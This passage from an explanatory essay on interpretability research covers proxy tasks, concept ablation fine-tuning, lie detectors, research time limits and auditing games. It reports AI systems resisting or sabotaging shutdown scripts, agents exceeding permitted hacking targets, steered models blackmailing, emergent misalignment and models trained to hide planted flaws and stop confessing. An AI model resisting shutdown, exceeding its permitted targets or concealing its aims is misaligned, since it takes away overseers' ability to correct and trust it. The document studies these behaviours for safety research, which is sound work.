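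The monitoring in place, whatever it was, did not stop the agents in time. Anthropic's case is more awkward for interpretability because its models had been through the most extensive white-box audits that any developer has described. Those audits found that Mythos 5 knowingly took transgressive actions, but knowing this did not prevent the breaches.

Internal methods might still have succeeded if someone had used them to monitor the agents as they worked, but a suitable probe would have been difficult to train. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, so a probe for hacking would have been active even when they were doing exactly what the test required. A useful probe would have had to detect that an agent had gone beyond its permitted targets, or believed it had.

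## What is a proxy task, and when can its result be trusted?

Researchers most want to know whether a method will work on future models that could cause a catastrophe. Those models do not exist yet, so researchers test the method on present models and hope that the result carries over. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, describes how to choose such a test. The company's interpretability team calls a project's real safety goal its North Star. A proxy task is an objective task, carried out on present models, whose result should show progress toward the North Star.

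The team came to this view partly because, when it worked on sparse autoencoders, it could not say how small their reconstruction error had to be or what reaching that level would allow anyone to do.

### From a safety goal to a task

A project starts with a theory of change, which is an account of how the work could help people develop very capable AI safely. The researchers choose one problem that this account depends on as their North Star, then look for a version of it that they can study today. These examples are adapted from the post:

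| How the work could help | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an AI that is scheming against people | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Find a goal that someone has trained into a present model |
| Catch an AI that is scheming against people | Detect deception in future systems | Detect present models lying in natural settings, such as when someone asks whether they faked a test |
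| Measure how well aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress such behaviour in a present model |
| Improve how developers fine-tune models | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Stop a model learning a cue that is in every training example, without changing the data |

The researchers try several methods on the task, starting with simple ones such as prompting and probes, and compare the results. The theory of change usually stays the same, but the researchers may refine the North Star. They should change or drop a task that no longer measures progress toward it.

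Some proxy tasks use artificial rules to imitate future conditions. For example, people may not be able to judge a superhuman AI's outputs, so researchers could simulate this by letting only a weaker model, and not themselves, read a present model's outputs. Other problems may not have a good proxy yet. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models. But the team is too unsure what these models will look like to study the problem productively now.

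### Benchmarks, products and predictions

A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compete for the highest score. A proxy task may also produce a score, but how the researchers got it matters too. One of the team's examples is the pair of features for known and unknown names. A high score for stopping a model from saying "I don't know" would mean little, because many ways of disrupting the model have that effect. The result was interesting because the researchers had not used refusals to search for the features.

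In a commercial application, the task itself is the goal. Google's probes for Gemini succeed if they now catch people asking for help with cyberattacks. If someone used the same probes to learn whether probes will work on much more capable models, those results would be only part of the evidence.

For Google DeepMind's team, a proxy task can also be a falsifiable prediction about how a model works. In a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, token by token. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The base model also backtracked fairly well when the researchers supplied the "Wait". They suspected that it had already learned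 how to backtrack but not when to do it.

If so, the base model should improve a lot if it gets only the timing of backtracking from the reasoning model. The researchers built this hybrid, using a steering vector to make the base model backtrack at those times. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour, not only about the researchers' own concepts. For example, showing that steering a model with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail would be better evidence than showing that some SAE feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent testing. A non-trivial prediction may be enough for a project that contributes an explanation, provided the explanation itself matters for safety. Researchers who contribute a method also have to compare it with existing ones.

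### How much should a success change anyone's mind?

The team judges a proxy task mainly by whether success would make researchers more confident that they had made progress on the North Star. Bayes' rule shows what this increase in confidence depends on. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose researchers think their method has a 30 per cent chance of being real progress. If it is, it will pass the proxy task 80 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, it will pass 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such methods, 30 will be real progress, and 24 of those will pass. Of the other 70, 14 will pass. A pass therefore raises the researchers' confidence to 24 out of 38, or 63 per cent.

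Now suppose that methods can easily pass for other reasons, so that 70 per cent of those that make no real progress still pass. Then 24 projects with real progress pass and so do 49 without it, so a pass raises confidence to only 33 per cent.

| Chance of passing without real progress | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 22% |

The second task is less informative whichever way the result goes. Researchers can rarely measure these rates, but the example shows why they should ask both whether a good method would pass and how a useless one might.

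### A worked case: concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the last example in the table of North Stars, came out of a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang that DeepMind's team also supervised. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them.

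One test of CAFT used emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code, and it became misaligned on unrelated subjects such as ethics, history and personal advice. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a misleading cue in the training data, where every example seemed to come from someone with malicious intent. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as educational material, the broad misalignment did not appear. A developer who can rewrite the data can therefore avoid the problem, but the rules of CAFT's proxy task forbid that.

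CAFT removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. One version finds candidate directions in the activations using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most, and the other gets them from an SAE. Someone then has to identify which directions represent the unwanted concept. Each time the model processes a training example, CAFT measures how much of those directions is present and subtracts it. The model can't use the concept to produce the training answers, so training is less likely to strengthen it.

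In the toy model from the first section, the sorting program had the activations (1.2, 1.6, 0) and a harmfulness score of 0.96. To remove the harmful direction, CAFT would subtract 0.96 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), which leaves about (1.2, 1.02, −0.77) and a harmfulness score of zero. But the harmful direction overlaps with "asks for code", so the subtraction also lowers that score from 2 to about 1.5. Removing an unwanted concept can therefore make it harder for the model to learn the task.

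Casademunt and Juang tried several methods and datasets before this one worked. One failed method removed the unwanted directions from the gradients (the calculated adjustments that training makes to a model) instead of the activations.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues later developed a related method called GRASP. They first fine-tune the model normally and find the strongest direction of change in each part of it. Then they start again and remove those directions from the gradients, so nobody has to label the unwanted concept. They compared GRASP with published CAFT results on a coding model with 32 billion parameters:

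| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code (the trained task) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with an SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, after three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Writing insecure code is undesirable, but here it stands in for a useful skill, so a high score is good. The model wrote insecure code 39.9 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. CAFT with PCA kept about 83 per cent of the increase over that rate from training and removed seven-eighths of the misaligned answers. The SAE version kept slightly more of the increase but removed only 40 per cent of the misaligned answers.

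CAFT with PCA did well on this task, but tests on other data are less encouraging. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tried a variant of CAFT that used GRASP's directions. When they trained the model on bad medical advice, the variant cut misaligned answers on other subjects from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent. When they trained it on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and the variant lowered it only to 0.459.

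*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes another test of CAFT, on three small models trained on synthetic documents about subjects such as cake baking. CAFT only modestly reduced the biases that this training had left. These tests make it less likely that the method works generally, but they don't refute the original CAFT result, because the directions were chosen differently.

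A simpler alternative to CAFT is to add a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, as described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The model learns to associate the bad behaviour with that line, so it misbehaves much less when the line is absent. This worked in three settings. A second 2025 paper with the same main title describes the method as easier to use than changes to training such as CAFT, because it only requires changing the prompts.

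Inoculation breaks the proxy task's rules because it changes the data. But the only assumption in the North Star is that nobody can remove the cue, and inoculation leaves the cue in place. The rule is therefore stricter than the North Star requires, and a developer who cared about the North Star should include inoculation in the comparison.

### A test that the wrong method can pass

Google DeepMind's team uses the example of a lie detector to show how a proxy task can fail. The detector catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. Suppose a test contains 100 lies and the model admits to 95 of them this way. The detector would catch those 95 and appear to work very well. But a model that deceives strategically might admit to only 2 lies in 100, and the detector would miss the other 98. The test measured how well the detector recognises admissions,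 which matched how well it recognised lies only because the model in the test admitted to most of them.

The team's own proposal, to detect lies in natural settings, avoids some of this problem, but researchers first have to find real examples and establish that the model was probably being deceptive. That can be difficult. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a different number from the one its tool had returned, but it turned out not to have intended to deceive anyone. The team accepts that it would be reasonable to delay lie detection research until better examples exist.

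With inoculation prompting, a good test result was incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and which recommended using it to train production models. But the paper argues that common remedies can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment returns when someone restores the inoculation line, paraphrases it or refers indirectly to the same behaviour. A test without the line would miss this. *Conditional misalignment* also found that training on examples that include the model's reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

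### Goodhart's law

Researchers can create the same problem by working too hard on one proxy task. The more they adjust a method to do well on it, the more likely they are to exploit the task's quirks instead of solving the underlying problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, given earlier as a reason not to train a model against a probe.

This can happen even if nobody cheats. In the earlier example, a method passes the task 20 per cent of the time without real progress. If the researchers try five versions of the method, each with an independent 20 per cent chance, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Getting at least one pass from the five then raises their confidence from 30 per cent to only about 39 per cent, instead of 63 per cent.

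Some of this doubt applies to CAFT, because its developers tried several methods and datasets. Luck alone is still unlikely to explain a fall as large as 4.0 to 0.5 per cent. But later tests by other people, on data not used to develop the method, deserve extra weight.

DeepMind's team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their proxy tasks by asking how the task could diverge from what they care about, what they would miss by relying on one measure, and what happens when the data changes.

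### Rival explanations

Joshi and colleagues discuss pragmatic interpretability in their 2026 position paper. They accept that researchers can judge a method by its usefulness, but want them to specify when success on a proxy task should carry over to new situations. Whether it should carry over depends on which other explanations the evidence rules out.

They rely on a ladder of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their example, researchers might find that activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. This is a correlation, on the lowest rung, and something computed in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. On the next rung, researchers change the activations, which establishes an effect only on the prompts they tried. The highest rung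 concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

The tests researchers try also affect what they can discover. Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart without a magnet.

In the numerical example, a method can pass without real progress because its success can have other explanations. CAFT's success could mean that the model never learned the malicious attitude, but the model might instead have become less coherent, learned the attitude in a different form, or learned to show it only in certain contexts.

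Some of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' results show why these alternatives matter. The misalignment rates in the CAFT table leave out incoherent answers. Including them raises the rate for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0 to 59.1 per cent, but the researchers give no such figure for CAFT. They also tested removing a labelled direction for misalignment from the gradients. With this method, 0.6 per cent of answers were misaligned after one pass through the training data and 3.3 per cent after two. They concluded that the model had come to represent the malicious attitude in new directions.

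DeepMind's team also looks for rival explanations. It warns, for example, that a direction for evaluation awareness might contain concepts related to misalignment. But its procedure doesn't require researchers to list the alternatives and rule them out before claiming success.

Joshi and colleagues' objection is much stronger against proxy tasks than against probes used on today's traffic. A developer can measure a probe's errors on that traffic without knowing exactly why the probe works, but proxy tasks are meant to support conclusions about models that nobody has tested.

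### Does the metric replace understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog essay, makes almost the opposite complaint, that researchers who chase results on tasks will stop trying to understand models. It describes two ways to judge a project, by whether it teaches us something real about a model and by whether it improves a chosen metric. When a project uses both, the metric tends to take over because improvement on it is the easiest progress to see. Interpretability researchers must also do the extra work of using model internals while competing against black-box methods that avoid it. The essay recommends committing to one aim or the other.

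Its main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and Anthropic acknowledges that the description may include things the activations don't contain. The essay concludes that the method fails as an explanation and might fail as a safety tool too.

That is a good reason not to treat a fluent description as evidence of what a model is thinking. But researchers could test whether the descriptions are useful by checking them against cases where they already know the answer. The competition with black-box methods is also fairer than it sounds, because a developer choosing between two monitors mainly needs to know which one catches more.

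Proxy tasks don't have to displace understanding. Venhoff and Arcuschin built their hybrid to test an explanation, and its performance mattered only as evidence for that explanation. The essay doesn't measure how often improving the metric displaces understanding in practice. The most plausible case is the DeepMind team's move away from sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders performed poorly on tasks.

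### Would anyone notice that a proxy had drifted?

Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the North Star. DeepMind's team tells researchers to look for flaws in their own proxies, but Amer objects that the team doesn't say when or how to do this, or who should do it. In an earlier version, Amer called this advice more of a norm than a solution and wanted a rigorous way to detect such drift before researchers waste months on the wrong thing.

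Researchers can't directly measure progress on the North Star, so they can't measure how far a proxy has drifted from it. But they can sometimes notice drift by measuring the same thing in two ways. For example, the UK AI Security Institute both counted Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested and asked the model directly. Someone trying to reduce evaluation awareness might have called the fall in remarks a success, but the model's answers to the direct questions suggested the opposite.

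The second measure has to be relevant to the risk. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a method that adds a direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training doesn't need to build the trait into the model. Developers remove the direction before using the model. Earlier researchers had recommended the method because models kept their general knowledge. Tang and colleagues confirmed that knowledge scores barely changed, but steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark by 39 to 85 percentage points, a much larger effect than it had on hallucination itself.

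Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which varied across safety benchmarks. On the largest model, safety did not change on one benchmark and improved slightly on another, but on a third the rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, testing only general knowledge, or using only one safety benchmark, would have given the wrong impression.

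### Practical checks

Before testing a method, researchers can try a deliberately useless one on the same task. Anthropic did something similar when it steered Sonnet 4.5 with random features. If the useless method often passes, the task is too easy to reveal much. The comparison should also include the best existing method, even if the task's rules exclude it, as they exclude inoculation prompting.

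After a method passes one test, the most useful next step is usually to test it on data that differs in a way that matters for the North Star. In the numerical example, passing a second test with the same 80 and 20 per cent rates would raise confidence from 63 to 87 per cent, assuming the two tests have independent weaknesses. If every method that passes the first test also passes the second, confidence stays at 63 per cent.

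Someone should also try to break the result, preferably a person who didn't develop the method. For the lie detector, they could collect lies that the model never admits to, along with stories in which a character says "I should lie now" but the model isn't lying. For a method like CAFT, they could train the model for longer, count the incoherent answers, and add prompts that resemble the training data. Deciding in advance which results would count as failure makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

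Researchers can also adjust a method using one measure and keep a separate measure for what they want to learn. Jack Lindsey, who led the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, thinks it is right to adjust the steering until it suppresses evaluation awareness, but wrong to adjust it to produce more misbehaviour, since the misbehaviour rate is what the experiment is meant to measure. Suppressing evaluation awareness was not enough to choose a steering vector, however. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to investigate what each one had changed.

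## How do researchers decide early that a direction has failed?

A proxy task can show that a method doesn't work, but researchers may spend months on an idea before they have anything to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team felt it had learned little from its first six months on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and it now tries to find out much sooner whether an idea is worth continuing. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that most things a researcher could do are not fruitful, so researchers need something that helps them fail fast.

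### Time limits

Google DeepMind distinguishes between focused and exploratory projects. In a focused project, researchers choose the proxy task near the start, so they know an approach has failed when it does no better on the task than existing methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning came from such a project.

In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity first, then look for a proxy task to check what they think they have found. They could continue indefinitely, because there is nearly always something else interesting to look at. The team therefore sets a time limit in advance. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, a target it calls aggressive. Every few days, the researchers ask what they have found and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. At the deadline, they try to turn their insight into an objective test, ideally after talking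 to someone outside the project.

Researchers who can't find a test may extend the exploration once, for another fixed period, and then should move on. Moving on can mean trying another approach to the same problem, so someone could spend a year on detecting deception and drop a dozen approaches along the way. Researchers whose experiments are slow, such as those designing new kinds of network, need longer time limits.

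The team is not entirely consistent about how strict the limit is. It tells critics that people can treat the limit as a reminder to check in after two weeks, and may continue if they still have ideas. Most people who enjoy a project will still have ideas, so this looser rule would stop far fewer projects than a strict one.

### Where to explore

Two weeks of exploration is more likely to produce results in a good setting. The team recommends "robustly useful" settings, which look worth studying under several views of how AI could go wrong and resemble future systems in important ways. Its examples include how reasoning models reach their answers, what models learn during fine-tuning, and real cases of deception by deployed models. Explaining why a deployed model deceived someone could help people build lie detectors, audit other models or correct training, so the work might still be useful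 if one of those plans failed.

The team leaves out toy models, very small language models and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw). It worries that people exploring them will end up explaining quirks that other models don't share.

One commenter on the post disagreed about model organisms, using the example of prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well on present models, but the commenter expected more capable models to detect it. Researchers could test this now by teaching a model about prefilling, which might reveal more about future models than another success on an ordinary one. One of the post's authors agreed that a model organism can test a specific prediction like this, but doubted that exploring one freely would lead to discoveries that generalize.

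Researchers can also combine the two types of project by choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days and then reconsidering the task. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's leading models. It looked for strange behaviour and signs that the model knew it was being tested, and found some of both, including apparent frustration ("My trust in reality is fading"). The work had been much less productive before the team had an overall goal in mind. The team often recommends this mixed approach over pure curiosity, especially to people new to research.

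### Simplest methods first

The team also saves time by trying prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, prefilling, steering and probes before more complicated methods. It develops a new method only if these simpler ones fail. If a probe takes a day to test and a new kind of SAE takes three months, trying the probe first adds only a day even if it fails. The team thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. Complicated techniques also have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs.

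What counts as simple depends on the tools a team already has. If a team has built tools for tracing circuits, tracing one may be a reasonable first step.

### The shutdown investigation

The team's main example is an investigation into whether a model was trying to preserve itself. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. A model with a strong drive to keep running would be dangerous because people might not be able to stop it when something went wrong.

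Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes recreating the experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked in a simulated computer terminal. It used a command to fetch maths problems one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that using the command again would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could not submit its answers. It could also find the shutdown script in the terminal and tamper with it.

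Studying the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. In a version that told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, it sometimes still didn't comply. Each time, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which mattered more. The researchers tested that explanation by changing the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 runs of each version:

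| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are submitted | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Submitting its answers early or looking at the files counted as failure, so the 7 per cent compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs.

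Gemini did not resist more when it was about to be wiped, and it did not resist after finishing its work, which is evidence against a self-preservation motive. The clearer instructions also stopped all resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models. The team stopped there, without having used any model internals.

A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, later got a similar result using Palisade's code. When told to allow shutdown, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown mechanism in about 15 per cent of runs. With DeepMind's clearer wording, it did so in none of 100 runs, though a true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce that result.

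Given these results, unclear instructions are a good explanation of what Gemini did, but the experiment had flaws. The clearest instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from clearing up that misunderstanding. When Gemini didn't comply, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, in 33 per cent of runs without an advance instruction and 89 per cent of runs with one. It might behave differently if it thought the shutdown was real.

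Some other models kept resisting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's tests of 13 models, in which o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

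DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts on its own version of the experiment and found them less effective than its own prompts, so some of the remaining resistance may have been due to wording. But Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's approach. DeepMind could not investigate because the models are closed to outsiders. It speculated that they might disable the script because doing so resembles solving a coding puzzle. This may be right, but the explanation that worked for Gemini evidently does not account for every model.

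A commenter on the original investigation also questioned what the successful prompts had shown. The commenter argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any unfinished goal, and that a model might understand this but give more weight to explicit instructions. A prompt could then stop this one behaviour but leave many others that follow from the same reasoning. A member of the team replied that a model that resists shutdown only to finish an assigned task is much less worrying than one that seeks to survive in general, because developers can tell it which goals take priority. The commenter was not reassured, and expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

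The team had asked whether this behaviour had a harmless explanation, and for that question it was reasonable to stop early. The work did not settle whether future models will resist shutdown, but studying Gemini for more weeks might not have helped much with that.

The case may also make simple methods look better than they are. According to *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a March 2026 post, conflicting directives can produce behaviour that seems interesting but is only a product of the set-up. Investigators then discover a flaw in the set-up rather than the model's motives. The shutdown experiment contained such a conflict, so reading the model's reasoning might work less well in a better-designed test.

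Later work still supports trying simple methods first. *Why Did My Model Do That*, another 2026 post, describes several investigations that used only black-box methods to study misbehaving models. Carefully changing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to check an explanation, although it was sometimes hard to tell what else a change had affected. In one case, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had been deceptive to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the investigators had constructed for it.

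*Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompts. The researchers then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. A researcher who wants to know which prompt change would alter a model's answer should therefore read the transcript before building any tools.

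### Exploring without a deadline

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people when Google DeepMind's post appeared, works with fewer restrictions. DeepMind says the team picks an interesting question and tries features, probes, steering and prefilling until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

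The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 started when a researcher wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often. The researcher had not set out to solve a task, but could tell at once that the result was worth pursuing.

Another project, led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey, took longer. It began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model adopts when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the direction in which their data varied most seemed to represent how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value on that direction would make it harder to jailbreak and less sycophantic without making it less capable.

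DeepMind's team thinks this project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. The team's own limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, could have ended the project after four weeks. But it argues that Lindsey's team can reasonably explore because, unlike most researchers, it has unusually good research taste and is often among the first to study a new model's internals, so it has a high chance of finding something.

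### What an early check is worth

The value of a time limit can be estimated with some illustrative numbers. Suppose that one direction in ten is fruitful, and that a full attempt takes 26 weeks and always succeeds if the direction is fruitful. A team that never checks partway through can make two attempts a year, for an average of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 successes a year.

Now suppose the team checks each direction after two weeks and continues only if it sees a promising sign, which 60 per cent of fruitful directions and 10 per cent of dead ones show by then. Out of 100 directions, the team continues with 6 fruitful ones and 9 dead ones. Each direction takes two weeks, and 15 per cent of them take another 24, so the average is 2 + 0.15 × 24 = 5.6 weeks. The team can therefore try about 9.3 directions a year. Six per cent of those succeed, which gives 0.56 successes a year, nearly three times as many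 as before.

If only 5 per cent of fruitful directions show promise within two weeks, the team abandons nearly all of them and gets 0.06 successes a year. Under these assumptions, the check helps only if at least 18 per cent of fruitful directions show promise in that time.

| When the team checks | Fruitful directions that show a sign | Dead directions that show a false sign | Successes per year |
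|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 0.20 |
| After 2 weeks | 60% | 10% | 0.56 |
| After 2 weeks | 5% | 10% | 0.06 |
| After 2 weeks | 60% | 50% | 0.22 |
| After 8 weeks | 60% | 10% | 0.29 |

The fourth row shows why the team wants an objective test at the deadline. If half of all dead directions look promising, the check hardly helps. DeepMind's SAEs could have passed the check repeatedly in 2024 if a better reconstruction score had counted as progress.

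The last row describes a field in which most good ideas need about two months, as the Assistant project did. In such a field, checking after eight weeks is better than never checking, and much better than checking after two weeks if hardly any results are visible by then.

The calculation also supports DeepMind's view of Lindsey's team. If half of all directions were fruitful, a year without checks would produce 1 success and a year with the two-week check would produce 1.5. The check would then increase successes by half instead of nearly tripling them.

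### Do breakthroughs show early signs?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected to this whole way of thinking in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how a project will have an impact steers people away from them. He thought it was nearly impossible to say in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will matter. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

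Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental, and that many people believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. He had suggested the shutdown investigation, so he was defending an approach he had helped shape. He later added that many improvements should each raise the chance of success, unless success or failure is already almost certain.

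Ngo then clarified that he thought engineering-style work could reduce risk, but only with luck, and that it could also do harm. He wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, though he was not claiming that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. Shah agreed that any particular approach could backfire but expected such work as a whole to help.

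The calculation so far has ignored that a breakthrough might be worth far more than an ordinary success. Suppose that nine in ten fruitful directions are ordinary and show an early sign 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is a breakthrough and shows one only 5 per cent of the time. A team that never checks gets 0.18 ordinary successes and 0.02 breakthroughs a year. With the two-week check it gets 0.51 ordinary successes but only about 0.005 breakthroughs, or one every 210 years instead of every 50. The check is still the better policy unless a breakthrough is worth more than about 22 ordinary successes. Ngo could reasonably say that Newton's breakthrough was worth more than that, and Shah could reply that reducing the risk from AI doesn't require a breakthrough of that kind.

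Ngo's argument is stronger against choosing projects by their expected impact than against time limits. DeepMind doesn't require exploratory projects to have a predicted impact at the start, and a testable prediction is enough to justify them at the end. Newton could not have foreseen satellites and would have needed much longer than two weeks, but his theory made predictions about the planets that others could check.

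*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), by David Bau, a computer scientist who studies interpretability, compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacle-making of Venice around 1600, which was enormously useful. Galileo heard about the spyglass in June 1609, built one within days and showed Venice's senators how to spot distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and saw craters on the moon and the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was hardly idle, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay.

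Galileo built his telescope and drew the moon in the same year, 1609, so a deadline of a few months would probably not have stopped him, but a rule that every project must serve navigation or defence might have. Bau also wants to learn what thinking is, whether or not the answer has a practical use. Researchers who share that aim have less reason to choose projects by their effect on AI risk.

DeepMind's team concedes much of this. It says undirected basic science may well produce the most important insights, and aggressive time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much weight to give such work, but they agree that some of the field should do it. They argue only that more researchers should move towards pragmatism, because many researchers like curiosity-driven work best and the field therefore probably has too much of it. That is plausible, although the team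 says it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on complete reverse-engineering, the most ambitious version.

The history of interpretability is of little help in choosing a time limit. Some of the findings that Potts credits with improving models did so quickly. Zeiler and Fergus presented their method and their better image classifier together, and H3, one of the improved state-space models, appeared about a year after Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in December 2021. But a two-week check depends on when an idea first looks promising, which can't be inferred from the date it became useful. These examples are also limited to ideas that survived, and nobody can list the good ones that researchers gave up too soon.

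A team could try to find out by continuing with some directions that had failed the check. In the example, if 60 per cent of good ideas show an early sign, about 5 per cent of the rejected directions are fruitful. If only 5 per cent of good ideas do, the figure is about 10 per cent. Continuing with 20 rejected directions would take a single team more than nine years and produce about one success in the first case and two in the second. A difference that small could easily be due to luck.

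## What have audits of deliberately misaligned models shown?

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can tell whether the investigators missed it. If investigators find no hidden aim in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether they missed one or there was none to find.

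Auditing games are the most developed proxy task for finding hidden aims in future systems. Investigators have often found the planted flaws, sometimes with help from model internals, but in most comparisons black-box methods have done at least as well as methods that use internals.

### Planting a flaw

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, that was given one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as flattering every user, appear constantly, while others appear only in certain conversations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

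The researchers trained each flaw into Llama in two ways. In transcript distillation, they told a version of Claude to act out the flaw, then trained Llama on 3,000 of the resulting conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 had the flaw. When they later told Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

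Many of these models readily admitted the flaw when asked, which a scheming model presumably would not do. The researchers therefore used an automated system to provoke confessions, had another model rewrite the answers without them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A tougher version of this training also penalised the original confessions. According to Anthropic, models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts before this training, and on fewer than 2 per cent after the tougher version.

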